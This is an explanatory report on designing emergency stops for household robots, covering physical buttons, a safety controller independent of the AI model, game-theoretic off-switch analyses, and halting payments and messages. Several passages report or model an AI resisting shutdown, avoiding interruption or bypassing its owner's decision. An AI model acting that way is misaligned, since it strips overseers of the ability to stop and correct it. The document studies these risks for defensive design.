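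## Reaching the stop control and making sure it is obeyed

In the soup scene, the robot comes to a standstill about a second after the owner presses stop. It keeps walking while the owner notices the child, finds a control and uses it. The control also has to work no matter what the robot's AI model, the software that chooses its actions, is doing at that moment.

### How far the robot travels

A simple formula gives an upper bound on how far the robot moves between the first sign of danger and a standstill:

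distance = speed × (human time + robot response time)

Suppose a person takes 1.5 seconds to press the button after the danger becomes visible, and the robot takes another 1.1 seconds to respond, the worst case that Ding and colleagues calculated for the Unitree G1. In those 2.6 seconds, a robot moving at 0.5 metres per second covers 1.3 metres, and one walking at 1.4 metres per second, as NEO does, covers 3.6 metres. The true distances would be shorter, because this calculation assumes full speed until the end. If the robot slowed evenly over the last second, it would cover about 1.05 metres at the lower speed and 2.9 metres at the higher speed, which is still enough to cross a small kitchen.

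People move too. Factory engineers use a related formula, from the standard ISO 13855, to decide how far a light curtain must be from a machine:

S = K × T + C

S is the minimum distance, T is the total stopping time, and C allows for how far a hand can reach through the curtain before the sensor reacts. K is the person's approach speed, which the standard sets at 1.6 metres per second for someone walking and 2.0 for a reaching hand. Ding and colleagues point out that if a humanoid is also walking towards the person, the two speeds add up.

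A child and a robot moving towards each other at 1.6 and 1.4 metres per second close a gap of 7.8 metres in 2.6 seconds. If the robot slows to 0.5 metres per second, they still close 5.5 metres in that time. Few flats have that much room, so the owner's button cannot be the main way to keep them apart. The robot's own sensors have to trigger a protective stop. If those sensors are as quick as the light curtain in the G1's cell, the distances fall to 3.3 and 2.3 metres.

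The 1.5 seconds is an assumption. No published study seems to have timed how quickly a surprised person presses a robot's stop button. *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection* (Stiber, Taylor and Huang, 2022) reports the closest evidence, a case study that recorded the faces of only five people while a robot made mistakes. On average, visible reactions began almost exactly when the error did, but the standard deviation was 2.2 seconds. Some people evidently saw the error coming, while others took seconds to react, and pressing a button takes longer than a change in facial expression.

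In *CALM*, Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2026) had a humanoid 1.18 metres tall walk towards 41 seated participants at 0.4 metres per second. The participants clicked a mouse when it was as close as they found comfortable. With its arms down, the robot came to rest 62 to 66 centimetres away on average, measured from its centre to the centre of the chair. With its arms stretched out in front, the average was 98 centimetres. The experiment measured comfort rather than surprise, since participants were waiting with a mouse in hand. But at that speed the robot would travel 1.04 metres in 2.6 seconds, so someone who first noticed it at the distance where these participants wanted it already stopped would probably press too late.

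The best-documented real use of a robot's stop button comes from a dance project. *Somatic Safety* (Benford, Caleb-Solly and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which professional dancers, some of whom wear prostheses, improvised with two robot arms. Two team members had to watch the robots with a red stop button at hand. Once, someone mistakenly played back a movement on one arm that had been recorded on the other. A dancer was leaning back on cushions nearby with her prostheses off. Twenty-seven seconds into the video of the incident, the arm changed direction and moved quickly towards her legs. Two seconds later it was close to her left thigh, and the team member holding the button pressed it.

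That was about two seconds for someone watching intently with her hand already over the button. An owner stirring a sauce would need longer. Even two seconds would raise the upper bound at 1.4 metres per second to 4.3 metres. She probably spent much of the delay deciding to press. For about ten seconds, people in the room had shown growing unease through glances, noises and changes of posture, but nobody had spoken.

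### People who see the danger and do not press

Even a marked button within reach may go unused. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts a death at Davis station near Boston. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator. The steps caught his shirt, which began to choke him. Station camera footage shows people walking past for over twenty minutes without using the stop button. Two of them pulled at him briefly and moved on. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and the man died ten days later.

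Such inaction is unusual. Perez, a law professor, cites research on CCTV footage in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. The two riders who pulled at the man were also trying to help. They may not have noticed the button or realized they were allowed to use it. A babysitter who has never seen anyone press a household robot's stop could fail to use it for the same reasons.

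In one of the dance workshops, the person holding the stop button hesitated for a different reason. One dancer was guiding the robots with her eyes closed during an improvisation when a robot arm swung down and touched the other dancer's back. The button holder tensed and her hand hovered over the button, but she did not press it. She explained afterwards that she had felt uncomfortable but trusted the dancer, who seemed to be taking the risk on purpose. She was probably right, since both dancers found the improvisation especially rewarding. But she was weighing the consequences of pressing the button, which ISO 13850 is meant to make unnecessary.

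One button holder did press, in the incident with the wrong recording. She said "sorry" and worried that she had not pressed the button properly. Benford and colleagues conclude that people need to practise, and they ask whether the button should go to an expert in robotics or an expert in dance. In a family, the grandson may understand the robot best, but the grandmother may be better at telling whether her husband is groaning in pain or just getting out of a chair, so both should have a button. They could practise when the robot arrives, while it is walking slowly with empty hands, and show the control to any visitors.

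### Five kinds of control

| Control | Who can use it | How it fails | If the connection drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button on the robot's body | Anyone beside the robot, including visitors and children | The person must approach the danger; the button may be out of reach | No effect if the button is wired |
| Wearable or wall button | The wearer, or anyone near the wall | It is on the bedside table, or its battery is flat | The press is lost unless the robot stops by itself when the signal disappears |
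| Phone app | People with an account and the phone in hand | The phone is locked, flat or in another room | The press is lost |
| Spoken command | Anyone within earshot whose speech the robot recognises | Noise, an unfamiliar accent, a forgotten wake phrase | No effect if recognition runs on the robot; otherwise the command is lost |
| Hold-to-run control | Only the person driving the robot | Nobody is holding it during autonomous chores | The robot stops if a timer detects the silence |

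A wired button on the body is the most dependable of these, but who can reach it depends on where it is. *Equanimity in HRI*, by Sienkiewicz and Indurkhya, notes that the humanoid Pepper has its button on its back, just below the neck, and the one-armed robot TIAGo has one on its base. A wheelchair user facing Pepper could hardly reach around it. A toddler or someone lying on the floor could reach TIAGo's button, but a standing adult would have to stoop beside a moving arm. *Care-O-bot 4 Safety* (2026) describes a better arrangement, with buttons on the front and rear of the torso and a separate wireless stop. A home robot could add a button near the floor for someone who has fallen. Even with several buttons on the body, the owner in the soup scene would still have to walk up to a pan of hot liquid to press one.

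A wearable or wall button avoids this, but it depends on a radio signal. *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (Bu, Bremers and colleagues, 2024) describes two motorised rubbish bins that hidden researchers steered around plazas in New York. During early testing, a robot went out of range just before it received the command to stop, and its motor controller kept carrying out the last command that had arrived. The team added a watchdog, a timer on the motor controller that shut down the motors after one second without a signal. To keep the robot running, the operator's equipment had to send commands continuously, even if the command was to stand still.

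A home robot needs such a timer too, but it should be shorter than one second, because a robot walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 1.4 metres in that time. A two-legged robot must also come to a balanced stand when the timer runs out, as the G1 did when Ding and colleagues cut its connection.

With a strict timer, the robot would stop whenever the grandfather took his pendant into the garden, and the family would soon disable the feature. As a compromise, the robot could continue light chores, relying on its sensors and body buttons for safety, but put down anything hot or heavy as soon as the last wireless stop went out of range. Nobody seems to have tested this in a home.

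Phones lose their connection too often for an app to serve as the emergency stop. If the robot stopped at every interruption, it would hardly get anything done, but if it ignored them, nobody could rely on the app in an emergency. Unlocking the phone also takes time, and NEO can walk 1.4 metres in each second of delay. An app is useful alongside physical buttons, for pausing the robot from the sofa or from work.

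A spoken stop command is valuable for people who can't easily use their hands, such as a wheelchair user with limited arm movement or a parent holding a baby. *VoicePilot* (Padmanabha, Karachiwalla and colleagues, 2024) connected a language model to Obi, a table-mounted robot arm that feeds people, and tested it with 11 older adults without disabilities. Saying "stop" permanently ended whatever the arm was doing, while "pause" suspended the task so that the user could resume it. Participants largely felt in control, but they had to begin each command with "Hey Obi". At an earlier demonstration, ordinary commands took a few seconds to produce a movement. The study did not time "stop" itself. If the robot took three seconds to respond, one walking at 0.5 metres per second would travel another 1.5 metres.

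A small speech recogniser on the robot could instead detect the single word "stop", without a wake phrase or a language model. It would sometimes react to the television or to people using the word in conversation. The robot could therefore treat the word as a request to pause, since a mistaken pause would do little harm. A person who needed the robot to stay stopped would still have to press a button.

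Spoken commands don't help someone who cannot speak, and very young children may not speak clearly enough. Padmanabha and colleagues mention eye trackers and head-worn motion sensors as ways for people with severe impairments to control robots. Either could pause a robot, but only with the right equipment in the right position. A large switch on the wheelchair, connected to the wireless stop, would be simpler in an emergency. The person could press it with a hand, a foot or the side of the head, and it should suit the movements they can still make when frightened or tired.

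With a hold-to-run control, the robot moves only while someone holds a button. Bu and colleagues used this on their robots and found it more sensible than a stop button on the robot itself, which might be driving away from the person trying to press it. Hold-to-run suits a remote operator or an owner with a headset, because the robot also stops if they faint or drop the controller. A frightened person may clench the controller, so industrial robot controllers often have three-position switches, which stop the machine when the user either lets go or squeezes hard. Hold-to-run makes little sense for a robot meant to do the laundry while the family is out.

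For most homes, the best combination is probably wired buttons on the front and back of the robot, at least one wireless button and a spoken pause. Someone who lives alone and cannot walk over to the robot should have a wireless button within reach, even in bed.

### Letting anyone stop the robot

A household can let anyone stop the robot but allow fewer people to restart it. A needless stop usually wastes a few minutes or lets dinner go cold, while failing to stop could leave a child scalded. If the robot checked who was pressing the stop button, it might not stop for a visitor or for a neighbour who had heard screaming and come in to help.

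The objection to making the stop control easy to reach is that people will press it by accident or out of malice. A toddler may press it for fun, and a dog may bump into it. Perez notes that even on an escalator, an unwarranted press can injure riders because the stop takes effect immediately. In a home, the person most at risk may be someone who depends on the robot. If a teenager stops the robot while it is feeding a relative who cannot use her arms, the relative can't finish her meal and may be unable to call anyone. A hostile family member could do this repeatedly to control her.

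Restricting the stop would be a poor way to prevent these serious harms. A raised collar around the button would prevent many accidental presses without slowing a deliberate one much. Designers can also make each press less harmful by ensuring that the robot can end every activity safely and that calls for help still work. The woman at the table should be able to restart the robot herself, without using her arms. The robot could record repeated presses by a hostile relative, but these are a form of abuse that it could not solve.

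There should be limits on who can stop a household robot. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong study robots that learn while people interrupt them. They aim to allow interruptions only in the ways that the designers specify, not by "anyone at any time". For a household robot, physical presence would be a sensible requirement for stopping it without a login. Anyone in the room could use a button, but a command over the internet would need a login. Otherwise, a hacker could stop robots across a city while some of them were helping people out of the bath.

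There seem to be no figures on how often people would stop a household robot needlessly, but Perez offers some on stops that never happened. He had two language models independently classify 1,213 incidents in which AI caused harm, and they found no stop in about 80% of them. In cases of physical harm where a stop had been possible but absent, what was missing was usually the technical capacity to stop the system, and less often the authority to do so. Most of these incidents did not involve household robots, and incident databases are a biased sample because they collect cases where something went wrong. Still, the incidents give some reason to worry more about stops that do not work than about people who press the button too readily.

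### Sending the command around the AI model

In VoicePilot, software turned a spoken "stop" into text, and a language model then had to interpret the text and call the function that halted the arm. If the model misinterpreted the text or its server was unavailable, the arm would not receive the command. The model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, and only 6 of the 11 participants succeeded at the first attempt when they asked for one quick scoop from a particular bowl. Current models would do much better, but the stop would still depend on the software whose mistakes it is meant to interrupt.

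There is also some evidence that a model may not cooperate with a shutdown. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish report in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026) that some language models have interfered with their own shutdown to finish a task. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* attributes such behaviour to ambiguous instructions rather than a drive for self-preservation. The design of a stop button doesn't depend much on which explanation is right. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to build shutdown mechanisms that work outside an AI agent's reasoning and that the agent cannot tamper with.

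In a household robot, this would mean a separate safety controller, a small computer with a short, fixed program that reads the stop buttons and accepts no instructions from the AI model. After someone pressed stop, the model could still produce commands to walk or reach, but the controller would block them before they got to the motors. Engineers can test a short program far more thoroughly than a neural network with billions of parameters.

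The safety controller also needs its own way to cut power to the motors. On a robot vacuum, it can just open a switch. A two-legged robot needs its balancing software in order to stop and stand, so the controller cannot bypass all of the robot's software. It can bypass the model that plans chores and send the stand command directly to the balancing software, then cut power if the robot keeps moving. On Ding and colleagues' G1, the program that receives the stop command runs on a computer without a safety rating. A separate, safety-rated computer on the robot would fix this, but the stop would still depend on uncertified balancing software.

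Cutting motor power does not stop the robot from making purchases or sending messages. A separate service should therefore hold the robot's passwords and payment permissions, and check whether the robot is stopped before carrying out any request. If the model held the password for the supermarket account, it could keep placing orders after the robot was stopped.

A manufacturer's engineers could test the whole arrangement by programming the AI model to send constant commands to walk forwards, then pressing the button and checking whether the robot stops as quickly as usual. They could then repeat the test with the model's computer frozen and with its network cable unplugged.

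### When deferring to a person pays off

A separate controller makes the stop button work when pressed, but a robot can also keep someone from pressing it. It might stand with its back button against a wall, for example, or finish a task while its owner is out of the room. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses game theory to work out when a robot would have a reason to leave its off switch available. The robot in the game tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

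Suppose the robot is deciding whether to clear a dining table with a half-finished jigsaw on it. It estimates a 60% chance that the owner would welcome this, worth +10, and a 40% chance that the owner would hate it, worth −10. If the robot defers, the owner makes the wrong decision at a rate e, either stopping a good action or allowing a bad one.

| Robot's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act immediately | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
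| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Defer to the owner | 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e |

If the owner is wrong 10% of the time, deferring is worth 5, which is much better than acting immediately. The two are equal at an error rate of 40%, which is also the robot's estimate of the chance that its plan is bad. Above that rate, the robot does better by ignoring the owner. In general, with these payoffs, a robot that estimates its plan is more likely to be good than bad should defer if the owner's error rate is lower than the estimated chance that the plan is bad.

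This is a problem when the robot is confident, since it may also be wrong. If it is 95% sure that the owner wants the table cleared, acting is worth 9 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10e, so the robot does better by acting without asking if the owner errs even 6% of the time. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a model where the robot learns a person's preferences from what they communicate. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, the robot leaves its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain. Its practical advice is to avoid machine-learning models that do not account for their own uncertainty.

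The error rate in the table is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make mistakes mainly when little is at stake, which favours deferring to them in an emergency. They accept that some people should not have the switch at all, and write that it would be irresponsible for a driverless car to show a "big red off switch" to a toddler it is taking to preschool alone. They add that this argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability, since the toddler's difficulty is with judgement. A home robot should therefore never give a press less weight because the person's hand shakes or their speech is slurred.

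The toddler example is less convincing for a home robot than for a car. A car that stops in traffic may cause a crash, but a home robot can usually stand still safely, and a toddler who presses the stop control because the robot is frightening may well have a good reason. The game also sets the value of switching off at zero, which is wrong for a robot that is holding someone upright.

Another assumption is that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, an AI assistant has code for deleting files that is equally likely to be for an old or a new operating system. The assistant knows which system the code is for and the user knows which system the computer runs, but neither can tell the other.

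| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best by refusing on the old system and agreeing on the new one, for an average value of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. Under the best joint strategy, the assistant sometimes acts without asking, which benefits the user even though the user is perfectly rational. Giving the user more information does not reliably solve this, and Garber and colleagues prove that in some cases it makes the assistant defer less under the best strategy.

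A household robot would often be in this position. For example, it may see that a pot behind its owner is about to boil over, while the owner knows that the plumber has just turned off the gas. A robot that only tried to maximise the benefit to its owner might sometimes be right to act without asking, but an emergency stop has to override it even then. The owner gives up a little expected benefit to have a control that works when the robot's estimates are wrong. ISO 13850 likewise requires the stop to override every other function. The game is more useful as a guide to training the AI model so that it has less reason to keep people away from the button.

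### What a robot learns from being stopped

A robot that continues to learn in the home may learn to avoid situations in which people stop it. Orseau and Armstrong illustrate this with a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, someone shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Going outside is therefore worth about 0.5 on average, less than sorting boxes, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners wanted it to go out whenever it could. A household robot that people often stopped near a grandfather might similarly learn to keep away from him, and one often stopped while carrying hot pans might learn to carry them only when nobody was watching.

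Orseau and Armstrong call a robot safely interruptible if it eventually learns to behave as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. They prove that Q-learning, a standard learning method, has this property under certain conditions. Q-learning estimates the value of an action by assuming that the robot will take the best possible action afterwards, so a forced halt does not lower the estimate. Sarsa, a similar method, uses the action the robot actually takes next, even a forced one, so it lacks the property, but a simple modification provides it.

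The proof requires the robot to sometimes ignore the button during learning, though less and less often, so that interruptions do not keep it from exploring. In one of the schedules that Orseau and Armstrong allow, a robot that has been in a situation 100 times can still ignore one press in ten. An emergency stop has to work every time, so a manufacturer could use such a schedule only in simulation.

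Orseau and Armstrong warn that leaving the interrupted episodes out of the training data is also likely to distort what the robot learns. Their proof for Q-learning also assumes a finite number of situations that the robot can revisit again and again, a condition that a family kitchen hardly meets. A manufacturer whose robots learn at home would therefore have to test for the problem directly. It could stop a test robot a few hundred times near one person, then measure whether the robot had started to keep its distance from that person or turn its buttons away.

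## Stopping purchases, payments and bookings

Stopping the robot's motors does not cancel an order it has already sent to a supermarket. In the second the robot takes to come to a standstill, its shopping software could send a €60 order to a payment company, whose computers would complete the purchase without the robot. The specifications that payment companies publish for software agents are the closest thing to rules for this. They describe how to cancel a purchase, but not what an emergency stop should do.

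### Can a household robot spend money yet?

No household robot on sale, including NEO, appears to pay for things by itself, but software agents can already do so. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Fortune, 2026) reports that OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can make purchases through whatever accounts a user connects. ChatGPT's agent mode asks for permission before it buys something and lets the user interrupt it at any time, according to AARP. *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (Axios, 2026) describes the two companies' plan for agents that eventually pay without a manual checkout each time, within spending caps, merchant restrictions and approval requirements that the user sets.

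The rest of this section uses such agents as a stand-in for a shopping robot. The comparison is reasonable for payments, since a robot maker would probably connect to the same payment systems. It is weaker for the people involved, because someone who interrupts a software agent is usually looking at the purchase on a screen, while the owner in the soup scene is looking at a child.

### Where the order is running

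Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* introduces a common standard for purchases by agents, created by Stripe, OpenAI and Meta. Adyen's *AI agent API integration with ACP* shows how an order moves through it when Adyen, a payment company, sits between the agent and the shop. The agent asks Adyen to open a checkout session, and Adyen asks the shop's server for stock and prices. When the shopper agrees to pay, a secure store for card details obtains a single-use payment token, a code that stands in for the card. The agent sends this token to Adyen with a request to complete the purchase. Adyen checks with the shop once more, authorises the payment and notifies the shop, which starts preparing the order. The agent receives a confirmation only after these steps.

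A robot that loses power just after sending the request therefore can't stop the order and doesn't learn that it succeeded.

Authorisation means the card's bank approves the payment and reserves the money. The charge, which takes the money, may follow at once or, as is common with groceries, when the shop packs the order.

| Stage | What the robot can halt alone | What needs a request to someone else | What only a refund can undo |
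|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | The whole purchase | Nothing | Nothing |
| In the basket | Its own request to pay | Releasing reserved goods; revoking a token the shop already has | Nothing |
| Authorised | Nothing | Cancelling the order and releasing the reserved money | Nothing yet |
| Charged | Nothing | Keeping the goods from leaving the shop | The payment |
| Dispatched | Nothing | Refusing or returning the delivery | The payment, possibly without the cost of returning the goods |

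The order becomes a committed action at authorisation. According to the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Checkout lifecycle*, an agent can cancel a session until it is completed, which happens once the payment has succeeded and the order exists. The protocol's *Checkout* specifies that the shop's server returns an error if the agent tries to cancel after that. The owner then has to cancel with the shop, like any other customer. *Checkout REST*, from the rival Universal Commerce Protocol, also lists separate commands for placing and cancelling an order.

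The outcome is uncertain while a payment is in progress. The Agentic Commerce Protocol locks the session during this time, but the session can still end in cancellation. Adyen tells agents to wait for the next status before doing anything else. A robot stopped during payment should treat the order as committed until the server reports otherwise.

Bookings go through similar stages, often without a payment. A physiotherapy appointment becomes a commitment when the practice confirms it, and the patient can usually cancel for free until a deadline. The deadline still applies while the robot is stopped. If the robot was due to cancel the appointment on Saturday and the family leaves the robot stopped all weekend, they may owe a fee on Monday. A stop that blocks everything also blocks cancellations, so the owner needs a way to cancel without the robot.

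### Blocking, revoking and limiting

Blocking new spending is the quickest measure because the robot can do it alone. A service outside the AI model holds the robot's payment permissions and refuses every new request while the robot is stopped, even if the internet connection is down. But this service can't recall a permission that a shop already has. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* describes a token that the agent passes to the seller, who then starts the payment. A shop could therefore take a €60 payment one minute after the robot has stopped.

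To prevent this, someone has to revoke the token. Stripe lets the agent do this at any time, and the seller can't create a payment with a revoked token. This is the simplest arrangement for an emergency stop, because a short program could revoke every outstanding token when someone presses the button. Other payment companies may not offer revocation. The Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* has a command for creating a token but none for revoking one.

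Cancelling through Visa takes more steps. In Intelligent Commerce, Visa's programme for AI agents, the consumer approves a purchase instruction and the agent later collects payment credentials for it. CyberSource, a Visa company, lets the consumer cancel before the agent has used those credentials. The request must include data verifying the cardholder's identity, and it may remain pending until the cardholder has authenticated. The example in Visa's *Cancel a Purchase Intent* uses a passkey, which people usually unlock with a fingerprint, their face or a PIN. An owner should not have to authenticate while holding a frightened child, and a babysitter would be unable to do it for them. The stop should therefore block spending locally on the robot first and leave Visa's cancellation for later.

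Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, relies mainly on expiry times to end permissions, which are digitally signed documents called mandates. In a closed mandate, the owner approves a particular basket at a particular price, while in an open mandate the owner approves conditions, such as a price limit, and the agent chooses the purchase later. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish its task, but it does not define a command for revoking a mandate early. The sample mandates in *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* last an hour, so if an owner pressed stop ten minutes after approving one, it would stay valid for another 50 minutes.

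AP2's *Implementation Considerations* advises developers of shopping agents to let users manage their active mandates, but leaves open how this should work when the user granted the mandate in a separate app, such as a bank's. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* allows payment companies to invalidate tokens they have already issued, but doesn't require them to.

A robot maker could close much of this gap itself. An agent can use an open mandate only by signing each purchase with its own cryptographic key, and AP2 suggests having ordinary, predictable code check the purchase before signing. If the maker set that code to sign nothing while the robot was stopped, the robot could not use its open mandates, whatever their expiry dates. Purchases signed before the stop could still go through.

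Removing a saved card from an app may not stop the robot from spending money. Crossmint, which provides payment software for AI agents, warns developers that permissions already granted to use a saved card keep working until they expire, unless someone revokes them or deletes the agent.

Spending limits still apply if nobody revokes a permission in time. A token under the Agentic Commerce Protocol covers one payment to one shop for one checkout, up to a maximum amount and until a set time, so with a €60 token the owner can lose at most €60. AP2 also allows a mandate that an agent can use once a month, up to twelve times. With a limit of €60 per purchase, the agent could spend up to €720 over a year unless the owner also sets a total budget, which AP2 supports.

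Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, introduced in March 2026, could help the owner dispute a purchase afterwards, but it would not stop one. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* describes it as a tamper-resistant record of the consumer's identity, the instructions and the outcome. Mastercard published the specification at once and promised developer tools for its own agent programme later, according to PPC Land's *Mastercard and Google's new trust layer could reshape how AI buys*.

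### The €60 order before and after authorisation

In the soup scene, the owner presses stop when the basket is full but unpaid. The service that holds the payment permission withholds it and revokes any token the supermarket already has, so no payment goes through. The groceries can stay in the basket until the session expires, in case the family still wants them, but the delivery slot may go to someone else.

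Suppose the robot sent the payment request a few seconds before the stop button was pressed, and the bank has authorised it. The supermarket has an order, the bank has reserved €60, and the robot's attempt to cancel fails with an error. The owner can ask the supermarket to cancel. If the supermarket has not yet charged the card, it can release the reservation, though the €60 may take a few days to reappear in the available balance. Once the card has been charged, the owner needs a refund.

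The robot may also stop between sending the request and receiving the answer, which risks a double charge. After the restart, its software finds a basket with no confirmation and might order everything again. The owner would then pay €120 and receive two deliveries.

A request identifier can prevent a payment from being processed twice. The robot attaches this unique code to the payment request and reuses it if it has to repeat the request, so the server can recognise the repetition. The codes are optional in the Agentic Commerce Protocol. Shopify requires one to complete or cancel a checkout, and OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec* tells shops to enforce their use.

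The robot has to save the code in memory that survives a power cut before it sends the request. If it loses the code, or builds a new basket from the same shopping list, the server will treat the second request as a new order. The robot should therefore first check the status of the old session with the server. If the session is complete, the order has been placed. If it is still ready for payment, the owner can decide whether to go ahead.

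AP2 is stricter and bars an agent from using an open mandate for another purchase until it has received a rejection of the previous one. If the reply is lost, the household can therefore end up with no order. For groceries this is better than a duplicate order, but for insulin it could be worse.

### What the law lets the owner recover

In the European Union, consumers can usually withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. Since 19 June 2026, EU law has required traders to provide a withdrawal function on the website or app where they sell. The right to withdraw does not cover food that spoils quickly, so the owner could return washing powder but not salad. It also does not cover hotel rooms, hire cars or leisure events booked for a particular date. Whether the owner can cancel those bookings depends on the seller's own terms.

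In the United States, federal law gives buyers no general right to cancel an online purchase because they have changed their minds. The Federal Trade Commission's "cooling-off" rule covers certain sales made at the buyer's home or in temporary premises, but not online shopping. Many American shops accept returns voluntarily, but they seldom take back fresh food.

The EU and the US both protect people against unauthorised payments. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a customer has up to 13 months to report such a payment, and the bank must normally refund it by the end of the business day after the report. US law limits a credit-card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. The limit for debit cards is also $50 if the customer reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of discovering the loss, but it rises after that.

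Rules on unauthorised payments are easier to apply to theft than to a robot's purchases. An owner who connected a card to the robot gave it some authority to pay, so a bank could argue that an unwanted purchase was authorised. US debit-card rules are a particular problem for the owner because, if a customer gives someone a card, that person's payments count as authorised until the customer tells the bank otherwise. The rules refer to a "person", and it is unclear how a court would apply them to a robot, but pressing a stop button does not notify the bank.

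The signed records could also count against the owner. If the owner approved purchases of up to €60 and the robot spent €60, the mandate would make the payment look authorised, even if the owner had pressed stop a second earlier. A manufacturer could help by recording the time of the press and sending it to the payment company with the revocation. It is uncertain whether this would win a dispute, since neither payment law nor AP2 defines what a robot's stop button means.

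### Should one button freeze money too?

An owner who presses stop because the robot walked towards a child can't tell what caused the behaviour. It may be a dirty camera, which has nothing to do with shopping, but it may also be the AI model that fills the shopping basket, or an attacker. AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI model reads, and therefore treats every AI agent as a potential attacker. Since the owner can't rule out these causes, a stop button that lets the robot keep spending doesn't fully stop it.

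The argument against cancelling payments and orders when someone presses stop is that most presses will probably have nothing to do with money. For example, a guest might press stop because the robot is about to step in a spilled drink. If this also cancelled the order for the grandfather's medicine or the rent payment, the family would soon hesitate to use the button. Cancelling an order can also do more harm than letting a mistaken one through, because the owner can often reverse a mistaken grocery order, but a missed dose may put the grandfather in hospital.

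This objection is convincing against a stop that cancels orders, but much less so against one that only puts them on hold. There is little reason for the button to cancel completed orders, since the robot would have to decide which ones to cancel.

A middle position is to pause new purchases, payments and bookings but let payments that the owner set up earlier continue. This is easy for rent paid by standing order, because the bank makes the payment without the robot. Medicine is harder because the owner may have told the robot months ago to reorder tablets when they run low, but the robot still decides when to order and perhaps where. If the robot is faulty or under an attacker's control, it could use that old instruction to spend the owner's money.

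Whether a payment goes ahead should therefore depend on how much the owner has already decided, not on when. A €25 payment to a named pharmacy on the first of the month can go ahead if the owner approved those details and a server outside the robot makes the payment. AP2's distinction between closed and open mandates could serve as a rough test, since an owner who signs a closed mandate approves the exact payee and amount, and can set a later payment date. A purchase under an open mandate would wait, as would a subscription the robot was about to start under a general permission to "keep the house supplied".

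This would still delay some medicine. Another adult can order it by phone, but only if they know the robot hasn't ordered it, so a hold on anything medical needs a deadline and a person to contact before that deadline. If nobody in the household could place the order, the manufacturer should not leave it to the robot. A standing arrangement with the pharmacy would be safer.

An owner may also object to an earlier payment, for example because the robot persuaded the grandfather to take out an expensive subscription. A separate control in the app could list every permission and scheduled payment and let the owner stop any or all of them. The red button would not help here, and the owner does not need to decide within a second.

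No published study seems to have compared these designs in homes, so choosing between them is a matter of judgement. Holding new spending by default looks best for a first product, because an unnecessary hold usually just delays a delivery, while a robot that keeps buying after someone has stopped it could empty an account. The hold should last until the owner restores permission to spend, in a separate step from letting the robot move again.

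## Stopping conversation, messages, recording and remote operators

Cutting off communication can do more harm than delaying a purchase, because people draw conclusions from silence and unfinished sentences. But a robot that keeps filming the room, or showing it to a stranger, has not really stopped. Koetsier points out that the NEO head shown without a body at the start of a film contains the cameras, the microphones, an internet connection and the AI. A stop that cut only the motors would leave all of these running.

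| Function | What an immediate halt means | Whom it could harm |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to people in the room | The speaker goes quiet, even in mid-word | A child who hears half a warning or is frightened by the silence |
| Sending messages and making calls | Nothing more goes out, and calls end | Someone who acts on incomplete news |
| Emotional companionship | The robot drops its affectionate talk, or all talk | A lonely person who relies on it |
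| Recording sound and video | Cameras and microphones switch off | An injured person who later needs evidence |
| Remote operation | The operator loses control, picture and sound | Someone close to a half-finished movement |

### Half-sent messages and dropped calls

The message about the ladder does no harm if the robot stops before sending it. But a stop can mislead the recipient when the robot splits its news over several messages. Suppose it has written to the grandfather's daughter, "Your dad fell in the hall this morning," and is about to add that he got up by himself and is eating breakfast. If someone presses stop between the two messages, she may leave work and drive across the city because she doesn't know he is all right.

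A separate service outside the AI model, like the one that holds the payment permissions, could prevent most of this. It would send each piece of news as one complete message and block new messages while the robot is stopped. Unsending a message is a weak remedy, because the recipient may already have read it. Apple's iMessage also allows unsending for only two minutes, and ordinary SMS doesn't allow it at all. The robot should not unsend a message on its own anyway, since the first half may be the part that matters. The owner can send a correction once the child is safe.

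A phone call can't be saved as a draft when the robot stops. If the robot is reading the grandfather's list of tablets to a pharmacist, the pharmacist could be left with half the list. The phone software could play a fixed recording before hanging up, saying that someone has stopped the robot and that the call is incomplete. Calls for help, however, may need to continue after the stop.

Scheduled messages can mislead in the opposite way. A family might want the robot to send a daily "all is well" text. If a server sends it at eight every evening without checking, the daughter will receive it even when the robot has been latched in the hall since noon and nobody has seen her father. The server should send the text only if the robot has recently confirmed that all is well. A missing message would at least prompt her to call.

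### A child talking to a robot that falls silent

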